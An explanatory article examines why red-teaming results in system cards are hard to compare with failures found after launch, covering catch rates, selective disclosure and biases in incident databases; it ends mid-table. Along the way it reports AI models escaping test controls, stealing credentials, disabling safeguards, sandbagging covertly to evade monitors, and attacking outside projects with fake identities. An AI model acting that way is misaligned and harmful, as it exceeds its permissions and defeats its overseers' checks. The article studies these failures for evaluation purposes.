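# Data and method problems in comparing what AI red teaming finds before release with what is discovered after launch

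## What is compared when red teaming is said to have caught or missed a failure?

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its developer can understand the failure or fix it. The companies that build the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do this before they release a model to the public. After the release, users, researchers and journalists find further failures. Comparing the failures found before and after release to count what the testing caught and missed is difficult, partly because "caught" and "missed" cover several different outcomes, and people outside the company can observe only some of them.

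Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red teaming" to the US military, which used it in the 1960s when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour. The term later spread to computer security. In AI, the testers may be hand-picked specialists, crowdworkers, or language models that researchers use to attack the model being tested. A common goal is a jailbreak, a request worded or arranged so that the model gives help it should refuse. Red teamers can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, whereas a benchmark is a standard test given in the same form to every model.

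Developers publish some results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. One that Anthropic published in June 2026 has sections on child safety, self-harm, election integrity, misuse of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. About two pages cover external red teaming. A finding in a system card may therefore not come from red teaming in the strict sense. In this comparison, a pre-release finding is any failure that someone working for or with the developer observed before launch, even if the developer didn't publish it.

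A launch can have more than one date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes staged releases, in which a developer first opens a model to a limited group. Harm can also occur before any launch. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their intended controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside AI company. Sorting failures by release date would put this case under testing, while sorting them by whether outsiders came to harm would group it with failures of models in use.

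Failures after launch are reported in several ways, including through incident databases and bounty programmes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so, but notes that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. Incident databases collect such events for the public, mostly from news reports. One of them, the AI Incident Database, records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on whether every claim is true (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Developers also run bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI encourages good-faith researchers to red-team its systems through its own programme.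 A bounty log records these reports and the developer's verdict on each.

An incident is an event and a failure is a weakness. One weakness can lie behind thousands of incidents, or behind none.

### The four fates of a failure

Red teaming catches a failure when testers find it and the developer fixes or reduces it before launch. For example, in its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that intensive automated red teaming had found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many kinds of request), and that the company widened its safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to cover more of them. Outsiders can check little about a catch, because if the fix succeeded, the attack no longer works, and the main evidence that the failure existed is the developer's word.

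Testers may also find a failure that is still there at launch, because the developer decided to accept it or because the fix did not work. For example, *Safety overview* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to perform certain sabotage tasks. It also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some of those monitors read. OpenAI disclosed both results on the day it released the model.

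Many cases fall between a catch and a failure shipped knowingly. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in how the model responded to users talking about suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems by updating the system prompt, or standing instructions, of its own chat product, claude.ai. Another company building on the same model without that prompt would presumably still have these problems, so the same failure would count as caught in claude.ai but knowingly shipped in the other company's product.

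Red teaming comes late in the schedule, which helps explain why failures ship after testers have found them. *Organization Matters*, a 2025 study of red-teaming practice, describes it as "the last pass", which typically begins after development is complete, so acting on a finding may mean revisiting expensive work.

A miss is a failure that was present at launch and that testing did not find. Some misses surface later, though they can be hard to recognise from outside. In September 2026 the public learned that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, one of several episodes Mills (2026) lists in *Scoop*. Earlier that month, as Fried and Sabin reported, OpenAI had disclosed two older cases, from October and January, in which models uploaded task material to public file-sharing sites without checking with the user first. The leak could be a miss or a known failure that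 came back. The answer depends on when staff first noticed the earlier uploads, which model the agents were running, and whether the two kinds of upload count as the same failure.

Some failures that red teaming misses are never discovered after launch either, because nobody triggers them, the person who does doesn't report them, or the harm is mistaken for something else. Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to identify a risk does not show that the risk is low, since bugs often evade testers, particularly those with limited access or resources.

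An outsider sees the catches and knowingly shipped failures that a developer chose to publish, plus the misses that became public. The developer sees all of its own pre-release findings, and it may also notice failures in production traffic (the real conversations and tasks that users run on a released model) without announcing them. The difference can be very large. Mills, relying on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, from both internal testing and real use, in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not yet public. The figure gives only a rough idea of how much is missing from the published record, because it doesn't count distinct failures. Companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs, some designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the same weakness can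 show up repeatedly.

### The catch rate and its ancestor in software

The number people would like to have is the catch rate: catches divided by all the failures that were there to be found.

Developers want to know the catch rate because they have to decide when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. A developer cannot fix a failure or plan for its return until it has appeared, and more testing reveals more failures but takes time and money. Governments have a stake too, since they and the companies rely partly on pre-release evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues for a public reporting system because testing cannot fully anticipate real-world use and private companies hold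 most of the information about what happens after launch. A credible catch rate would help legislators choose between requiring more tests and requiring more reports, and could help insurers price the remaining risk.

Software engineers use a measure of this kind called defect removal efficiency, which is the number of defects removed before release divided by all the defects found up to a fixed date after it. Jones (1996), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, wrote that many top companies had used it since the 1960s. In a later article with the same title, Jones (2011) calculates the total by adding the defects customers report in the first 90 days after release to those recorded during development. If the development team found 90 and customers reported 10, the efficiency is 90 per cent. Jones put the US average in 2011 at about 85 per cent and the best projects at 99.

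Managers can also use the measure to decide where to direct effort. In Jones's figures, formal code inspections removed 85 per cent of defects on average, while automated unit testing, which checks small pieces of a program separately, removed 40 per cent. AI developers would find similar figures for their red-teaming methods very useful.

Even in software, the measure varies with the cut-off date and with what counts as "removed". An industry benchmarking group counted customer reports for only 30 days, and Jones notes that its efficiency figures came out higher for that reason alone. Jones defines the measure as the share of defects found *and repaired*, but his worked example uses defects found. The difference between the two is the failures that a company ships knowingly. *Post-Release Defect Removal*, a chapter of the book Jones wrote with Olivier Bonsignour, does distinguish the defects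 in delivered software that testers found but nobody repaired in time from those that nobody knew about.

The most basic assumption concerns the denominator, the total number of defects in a program, which nobody ever counts in full. Engineers count the defects found so far and hope that few remain or, in the version given in teaching slides from RIT (the Rochester Institute of Technology), that the total will converge as discoveries slow after release. Jones also had data from more than 13,000 projects, which averaged about five defects per function point, a standard unit of software size. An engineer could use that average to guess the total before anyone had found a defect. It is hard to see what would allow a similar guess for a language model, which can fail in any conversation on any subject.

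### A worked example

Suppose a model has exactly 100 equally serious failures before launch. Testers find 60, and the developer fixes 45 of those and ships the other 15. Of the 40 that testers do not find, 10 become public within a year and 30 never do. The catch rate is 45 per cent. The share of failures found, which people often mean by "caught", is 60 per cent.

An outsider knows none of these totals and has only the system card and the public record. The obvious calculation is to divide the number of published findings by the sum of published findings and later public failures. If the card lists 12 findings and 10 other failures become public during the year, the result is 12 divided by 22, or about 55 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with the number of findings in the card and the number of misses that become public during the year.

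| Findings listed in the system card | Apparent catch rate if 10 misses become public | Apparent catch rate if 30 misses become public |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37.5% | 17% |
| 12 | 55% | 29% |
| 30 | 75% | 50% |

The model, the testing, the fixes and the 40 failures released undetected are the same in all six cells. The apparent rate doubles or triples down each column because the developer wrote more in the card, and falls by a third or more across each row because more people used the model, a newspaper investigated it, or the outsider waited longer before counting. Some cells are fairly close to 45 or 60 per cent, but only by chance, and an outsider could not know which ones.

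The numerator is also ambiguous, because the 12 published findings might be 12 catches or 12 failures that the developer shipped and chose to warn people about, and the division counts both the same way. If five of the 15 shipped failures also surface during the year, and the card did not mention them, the outsider counts 15 later failures instead of 10, treats them all as misses, and gets 44 per cent.

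Full access to the developer's files would help a good deal but would not solve the problem. With all 60 findings and 10 public misses, Jones's method gives 60 divided by 70, or 86 per cent. That is about the average for American software projects in 2011, even though the model's testers overlooked two failures in five. But this error has a known direction. As more misses come to light, the figure can only fall, to 67 per cent when 30 are public and to the true 60 per cent when all 40 are. An outsider can't tell the direction of the error, because the numerator of 6, 12 or 30 depends on editorial choice.

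The first difficulty is selective publication. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found that the organisers had publicly shared specific examples of harmful behaviour for only half of them. Reporting bias affects the record after launch, since a failure becomes public when somebody notices it and thinks it worth reporting. Exposure, the number of opportunities a failure has had to occur, matters just as much. Ten public failures after a month with a thousand users is a very different result from ten after a year with a billion. Krishnan made the same criticism of defect removal efficiency, which does not account for how many customers a product has or how long it has been on the market.

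The example also assumes that failures come in countable units, which they mostly don't. Mills reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the model's attempts to escape a sandbox (a sealed test environment) at 1.5 per cent of runs in an adversarial experiment. That is a rate of behaviour, whereas failures found after launch are usually events. OpenAI acknowledged something like this mismatch in a September 2026 post, quoted by Gizmodo, which said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents as well as the misalignment properties of its models. Comparing a rate with an event requires a matching rule to decide whether a test finding and a later failure are the same failure, and reasonable people will write different rules. Li and colleagues let the developer choose the rule, and one of their options counts a failure as new only if the existing fixes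 would not have dealt with it.

The example assumed that all failures were equally severe. When severity varies, developers can game the counts. The RIT slides warn that engineers can make many defect metrics look good by finding more or fewer cosmetic problems, and a developer that padded its system card with trivial findings would improve its figures in the left-hand column of the table. The example also included 30 failures that never surfaced. Neither the developer nor the outsider can look those up, though statistical methods can estimate how many failures remain unseen, under assumptions about how the searching was done.

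## What do system cards leave out?

In the worked example, the developer's system card listed 12 of the 60 failures that testers had found. Real developers also leave out some failures, although outsiders don't know what proportion reaches the card. The selection happens in several steps, most of them before anyone starts writing the card.

Suppose a tester at an outside firm gets an unreleased model to help write a working cyberattack. The public will probably read about it only if the firm had asked for cyberattacks, the version tested resembles the one released, and the developer has fixed the problem or is willing to admit that it hasn't. Someone must then choose this case from a long list and describe it, rather than only counting it in a percentage.

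### The topics that testers probe

Developers tell testers what to look for, and the wording of those instructions affects the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares the instructions for 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Some defined each category of harm, while others never explained what would count as harmful. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same kind of harm can have instructions with almost nothing in common. Outsiders often can't check for such differences, because some organisers mention red teaming in their reports without describing the instructions.

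The researchers then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took five sets written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each set in nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, making 45 sets in all. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each set, refined them with a standard automated method, and tried them on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another model scored each reply on a ten-point scale, and the researchers counted a score of six or more as a success. This left 20,812 usable results.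 The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad domain only | Subdomain | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Attack instructions that named one specific harm succeeded more often than broadly worded ones only for psychological harm. On GLM-5.2, which has strong safeguards, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, compared with about 5 per cent for either of the narrower versions. Feffer and colleagues think that naming something like ricin triggered refusals that vaguer requests avoided. Alternatively, broad instructions may leave room for milder requests, which a model is more likely to grant. The success rate can't distinguish between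 these explanations because it pools harms of very different severity.

The length of the instructions also mattered. Attacks succeeded 18.0 per cent of the time with short instructions, 14.9 per cent with medium-length ones and 19.2 per cent with long ones. The success rate was higher for instructions with worked examples than for those without (21.7 against 14.4 per cent), and lower for instructions that defined harm than for those that did not (15.1 against 18.7 per cent). The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the rest because each of the five original sets either had the feature or lacked it, so some other difference between the sets could be responsible.

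The researchers also estimated how much the odds of a successful attack depend on the kind of harm and on the model under attack. A typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical difference between models changed them by a factor of 1.31. Both estimates are rough because they are based on only three kinds of harm and five models. The main patterns held when the researchers added an unnamed frontier model (one of the most advanced available), both as the attacker and as the target.

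Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a success rate without the instructions behind it. That seems too strong for a shift of two percentage points. But if a rate rises from 14 to 22 per cent because someone added examples to the instructions, a reader could easily mistake the rise for a change in the model. The experiment measured how often attacks worked and used no human testers, so it doesn't show how much instructions change the number of *different* failures that people find.

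A topic that no developer thinks of won't appear in the instructions. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers name with the harms that reach the news. In July 2024 the researchers collected 461,181 model cards, which describe models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in about 53,000 of those the developer had left the site's template unfilled. Removing copies left 2,672 cards with distinct content. The researchers used a language model to extract the risks, merged duplicates, and sorted 2,863 risks into the same categories as 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

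Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias, which cover over half of the harms in the database. But the largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which developers underrepresented. Rao and colleagues also examined academic researchers' lists of risks and found little attention to fraud and manipulation there either. They suggest that such harms depend on what people decide to do with a model, which is hard to predict.

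Most of these cards describe models far from the frontier. Naming a risk is also different from observing a failure in testing, and the researchers compared proportions in broad categories without linking the incidents to the models in the cards. Frontier developers do test for some of the neglected harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes staff tests of how the model handles requests to help commit fraud. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. A developer can therefore test for manipulation and still learn little about how it would work on real people.

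### From the test to the page

Testers often work on something slightly different from the finished product. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of those days. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested several pre-release versions, one of which was "helpful-only", meaning it lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI also ran many of its own tests without the filters and monitors that protect the public product.

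In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the highest. Safety tests run at the lowest setting can't reveal a failure that appears only when the model reasons at length.

Anthropic reports on the final snapshots of its model unless it states otherwise, and notes which configuration each test used, which makes the results easier to interpret. However, if testers find a failure in an earlier snapshot and further training removes it, the failure may never appear in the card. The card can therefore understate both how much went wrong and how much the testers achieved.

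If the tester's cyberattack still works on the later version, the developer has to decide whether to fix it. Describing an unfixed attack is dangerous because anyone could copy it, but describing a fixed one is safer and reflects well on the company. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that its searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that produced help with exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and that it put mitigations in place, but it does not give the number of jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card describes a similar routine in which staff reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again.

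If developers report mainly the problems they fixed, the card will overstate their success rate, much as the published trials of a drug can look better than the full set. In the worked example, the developer fixed 45 of the 60 failures that testers found, or 75 per cent. If 11 of the 12 failures in its card were fixed ones, a reader would conclude that the developer fixes 92 per cent of what it finds.

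A system card can leave out jailbreaks that testers found but that did not meet the developer's criteria. OpenAI hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks in Astra, and reports that none of them found one that qualified. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit while leaving the model able to do the harmful task. This threshold is sensible, since a jailbreak that yields useless attack code is not much of a threat. But readers can't tell from the result whether the firms found nothing or found dozens of partial jailbreaks that a later attacker could improve. How much the result proves also depends on how hard the firms tried.

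A system card may not describe every finding that clears the threshold. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra take the final turn. A monitor flagged 34 cases at severity 3, which means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI describes four of them. In one, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. Readers can't tell whether these four cases are typical or the worst, or whether the other 30 involve the same few weaknesses.

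System cards report most findings only as part of a rate. Astra received about half as many severity-3 flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. When OpenAI tested Astra on simulated office work, giving it a policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent of the relevant tests, but data leaks stayed at about 4.5 per cent. The overall rate improved slightly and would have hidden this difference if reported alone.

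A rate is even harder to use without the total it was calculated from. Anthropic's executive summary reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, and very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million, but the summary does not state how many completions Anthropic monitored.

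Outsiders have trouble checking even the figures that system cards include. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, analysed the card that Anthropic published in June 2026 and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results.

Cards also change after publication. OpenAI added six entries to the Astra card's change log in less than four weeks. It corrected some health scores, removed a comparison chart it thought confusing, and added results from updated alignment tests. On one updated test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 7.3 per cent of runs, up from 5 per cent on the original test. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further addenda for later models. Anyone who compares a card with later failures needs to record which version they used.

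### Two cards from September 2026

The table compares the Astra card with the executive summary and introduction of Anthropic's card, which runs to more than 200 pages.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, summary and introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | No number for jailbreaks found internally; no qualifying jailbreaks from four outside firms | No total; a rate for some behaviours |
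| Tester hours | No human hours for jailbreak testing; 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated work; three days for Apollo | None |
| Version tested | Differs between tests; named for several outside tests | Final snapshots unless stated otherwise |
| Severity | Scale from 0 to 4 for simulated coding tasks, with counts; separate ratings for jailbreaks | Labels for individual problems, such as "low" for one incident |
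| Problems unresolved at launch | Several, including evasion of monitors | Several, including less honesty under pressure |

The most exact figure for effort is the 200,000 GPU-hours, a measure of computing time, but it is hard to use because it covers only one portion of the automated red teaming and leaves out the computing that the attacking models needed. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6, but this doesn't show that it tested Astra less, because the company says that its newer attack methods achieve more with the same computing. It would help to know how many new jailbreaks testers found per thousand GPU-hours and how that rate changed during testing, which can't be calculated from the effort alone. If the rate had fallen close to zero, testers might have been running out of jailbreaks to find with those methods.

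### The problems that developers do admit

Both cards include some unfavourable results. OpenAI's reports tests by the UK's AISI, which gave Astra difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. It attacked open-source projects, and in some cases created fake identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that influenced the model's behaviour.

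OpenAI also measured how well Astra could evade monitors. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the chain of thought detected less than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models. The model was also more likely to lie when a system prompt instructed it to and the harm seemed low. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach.

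Most of these admissions concern general tendencies of the model. A developer can't remove such tendencies quickly, and describing them gives an attacker little to copy. Specific jailbreaks seem to appear in the cards mainly after the developer has dealt with them. Two cards are limited evidence for that pattern, but if it holds more widely, an outsider who sees a jailbreak published after launch has little chance of telling from the card whether the developer missed it or knew about it and shipped the model anyway.

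A system card can also disclose a problem but make it seem milder than it is. Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. In the incident that worried the company most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic noted that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both problems. Readers of those cards would have known about the tendencies, but not how severe they could be.

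### Could developers publish the counts?

The safeguards section of the Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI says it left out information that could help attackers. It did not publish its detailed scenarios for biological attacks. It also withheld the names of products in which Astra had found previously unknown security flaws, explaining that the makers may not have fixed the flaws yet.

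These are good reasons for keeping methods secret, but much weaker reasons for hiding totals. If a company announced that its testers had found 43 universal jailbreaks and that three still worked, an attacker would learn that some exist but not how to build one. OpenAI already writes that such jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model based on deep learning. A narrower count could be a problem, because revealing one unfixed gap in the filter for a particular pathogen would tell an attacker where to look. The developer could combine that count with others, or publish it later.

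Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI publishes numbers while withholding details. It reports that Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets in a test of sandboxes and related software, but doesn't name the software because nearly all of the flaws were previously unknown. If that count is safe to publish, the number of jailbreaks probably is too. OpenAI wouldn't need to collect new data, since it already tracks the outside firms' findings, and whether it has fixed them, throughout testing.

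Length is an even weaker reason, because the counts would fit in one row of a table.

Legal exposure is a more serious objection. A plaintiff could use the number of known failures a company left unfixed as evidence of what it knew, and could then demand a list of them. Both companies already take some of this risk when they describe unresolved problems, but their lawyers may consider publishing a count riskier than admitting a general tendency. The objection applies mainly to failures that a company knowingly shipped. Publishing only the total found or only the number fixed would be safer, since publishing both would reveal how many were left unfixed.

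Readers could also misread the counts. A developer that tests for longer will probably find more failures and may therefore look worse. One team may also report three jailbreaks where another would report a single jailbreak with three variants. Developers would need to publish each count with the rule for separating one finding from another, the hours spent testing, and a description of what testers were looking for. Where the exact instructions to testers are too sensitive to release, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing their features, such as length, specificity, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm. Outsiders could then at least judge whether two developers had asked their testers to do similar work.

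## Which failures reach the incident databases?

In the worked example, testers overlooked 40 failures, and 10 of those became public within a year. The 10 are almost certainly not a random sample of the 40, because some failures are much easier to notice and report than others. This limits what outsiders can learn from them about what testing misses. Researchers who study harm after launch often rely on three public databases, each of which collects entries differently.

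### How the databases collect entries

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in news articles, court filings and other sources. Human editors decide whether each source describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also run keyword searches. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 additions between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to Incident 1618.

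The editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They also require actual harm or near harm, and under Atherton and McGregor's guidance, near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually doesn't. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it, that is usually an "issue", which the database separates from incidents. These rules are reasonable for a record of harm, but they exclude much of what red teamers look for. A jailbreak that a researcher publishes the day after a model's release is a post-launch discovery, but it may never become an incident unless someone uses it to do damage.

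The OECD's monitor collects and classifies AI incidents automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

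The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 entries on 2 December 2026, up from about 18,712 at the OECD's end-of-October count. It grew by roughly 27 entries a day, while the AI Incident Database adds fewer than two. Much of the difference comes from what the monitor counts as an entry. Of nine entries dated 2 December, six were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning of human extinction and the Greek prime minister's warning to students about deepfakes. The monitor also tends to treat an article published more than four days after an event as a new event, so a death and the lawsuit that follows months later can become two entries.

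The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy (AIAAIC) Repository. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can propose an entry through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check it against the repository's criteria. On the form, AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies where secrecy about a system played a part, so a public dispute can presumably qualify even if nobody shows that the AI malfunctioned. An undated self-description in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* gives the repository's size as "1,000+" entries.

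### How small losses add up

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that an AI system contributed to it. A record of the harm must survive and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions.

Losses at these stages multiply, as the table illustrates with invented pass rates. Each column starts with 1,000 harms and shows how many remain after each stage.

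| Stage | 90% pass each stage | 70% pass each stage | 50% pass each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| Attribution to AI | 810 | 490 | 250 |
| Recording | 729 | 343 | 125 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 656 | 240 | 63 |
| Capture by the database | 590 | 168 | 31 |
| Within the database's scope | 531 | 118 | 16 |

If 70 per cent of harms pass each stage, fewer than one in eight reaches the database. The differences between columns are a bigger problem for anyone comparing kinds of failure. Harms in the left-hand column pass each stage less than twice as often as those in the right-hand column, but they end up with about 34 times as many entries. A reader of the database would think they were far more common, although each column began with 1,000 harms.

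In practice, a much larger share of cases can be lost at a single stage. Mengesha and colleagues cite US surveys carried out between 2005 and 2017 suggesting that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints.

A shocking chatbot reply to an American user reaches the incident databases easily. The user sees it at once, knows that a chatbot wrote it, and can post a screenshot. If the post goes viral, the company may issue a statement, and journalists then have a story that names the product.

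Dependence on a chatbot can develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 child-related incidents from the three databases, warns that dependence and subtle persuasion are probably under-counted because they rarely produce an event to report. All of the incidents came through third parties, such as journalists or litigants, and none includes a child's own account.

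A fraud victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic, and even one who does usually can't tell which company's model produced it. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that more than a third of the AI Incident Database's entries since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton, who edits the database, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the reports implicate Meta without identifying the tool that made it. Such entries are little use for judging red teaming, because nobody knows which developer's system card to compare them with.

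Language also affects which incidents are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases that foreign media had largely ignored. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July concern Kosovo, which gives some idea of what editors can overlook elsewhere. Atherton's previous roundup describes similar searches of other non-English media, so the editors are trying to reduce this bias, but they can only search a few places at a time.

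Whether an AI agent's failure becomes public depends heavily on who sees it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for deceptive or otherwise worrying behaviour by AI systems in public posts on X. It notes that these posts skew towards dramatic behaviour seen by users with enough technical knowledge to recognise it. Developers inside companies may see the same behaviour, but confidentiality rules can stop them from sharing the transcript. An agent's failure in a hobbyist's project may therefore become public sooner than the same failure in a bank.

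AI developers could fill some of these gaps from user complaints and bug reports, but McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that legal liability deters them here too. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared pool of incident data. Eight years after work on the database began, they had not done so on the scale McGregor wanted.

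### Separating reporting, use and harm

Suppose a database has three times as many entries about a chatbot this year as last year. The chatbot may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may be reporting a larger share of the harm. A simple formula shows how these possibilities combine:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

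A chatbot can become safer per use while its entries in an incident database increase. If use triples, harm per use halves and the share of harms recorded doubles, the number of entries triples (3 × ½ × 2).

Changes in reporting are large enough to be a concern. Booth reports that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. Starting in 2022 may also exaggerate the rise. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that limits on data collection reduced the number of reports the database took in in 2022, although editors may since have added some of the missing reports.

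Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the three factors. Their framework begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. An analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, preferably from an official register. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to answer. Incident databases mostly supply a minimum for the harm estimate, since the true total should be at least as large as the recorded total.

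Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in harm per exposure. In the framework, a problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. If exposure is falling, the problem is "concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "receding" when it is falling too. The analyst also states how uncertain each estimate is, and a simulation shows how often each label would result. If the evidence can't establish the direction of a trend, the problem is "unclassifiable".

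The framework compares two periods because this cancels some biases. A source that captures 2 per cent of harms in both years shows the right trend, even if nobody knows what share it captures. This works only if the bias is stable, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives two reasons why it may not be. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of coverage is probably the stronger effect.

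News coverage of accidents does not necessarily settle down over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites evidence that news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even as such accidents became less frequent. Attention per AI incident could settle down or rise, and the pattern could vary by type of harm.

### The self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year include a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, judge whether each entry matched, and estimate how many cases it represented. They also searched the OECD's monitor, then estimated harm and exposure from other sources.

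| | 2024 | 2025 |
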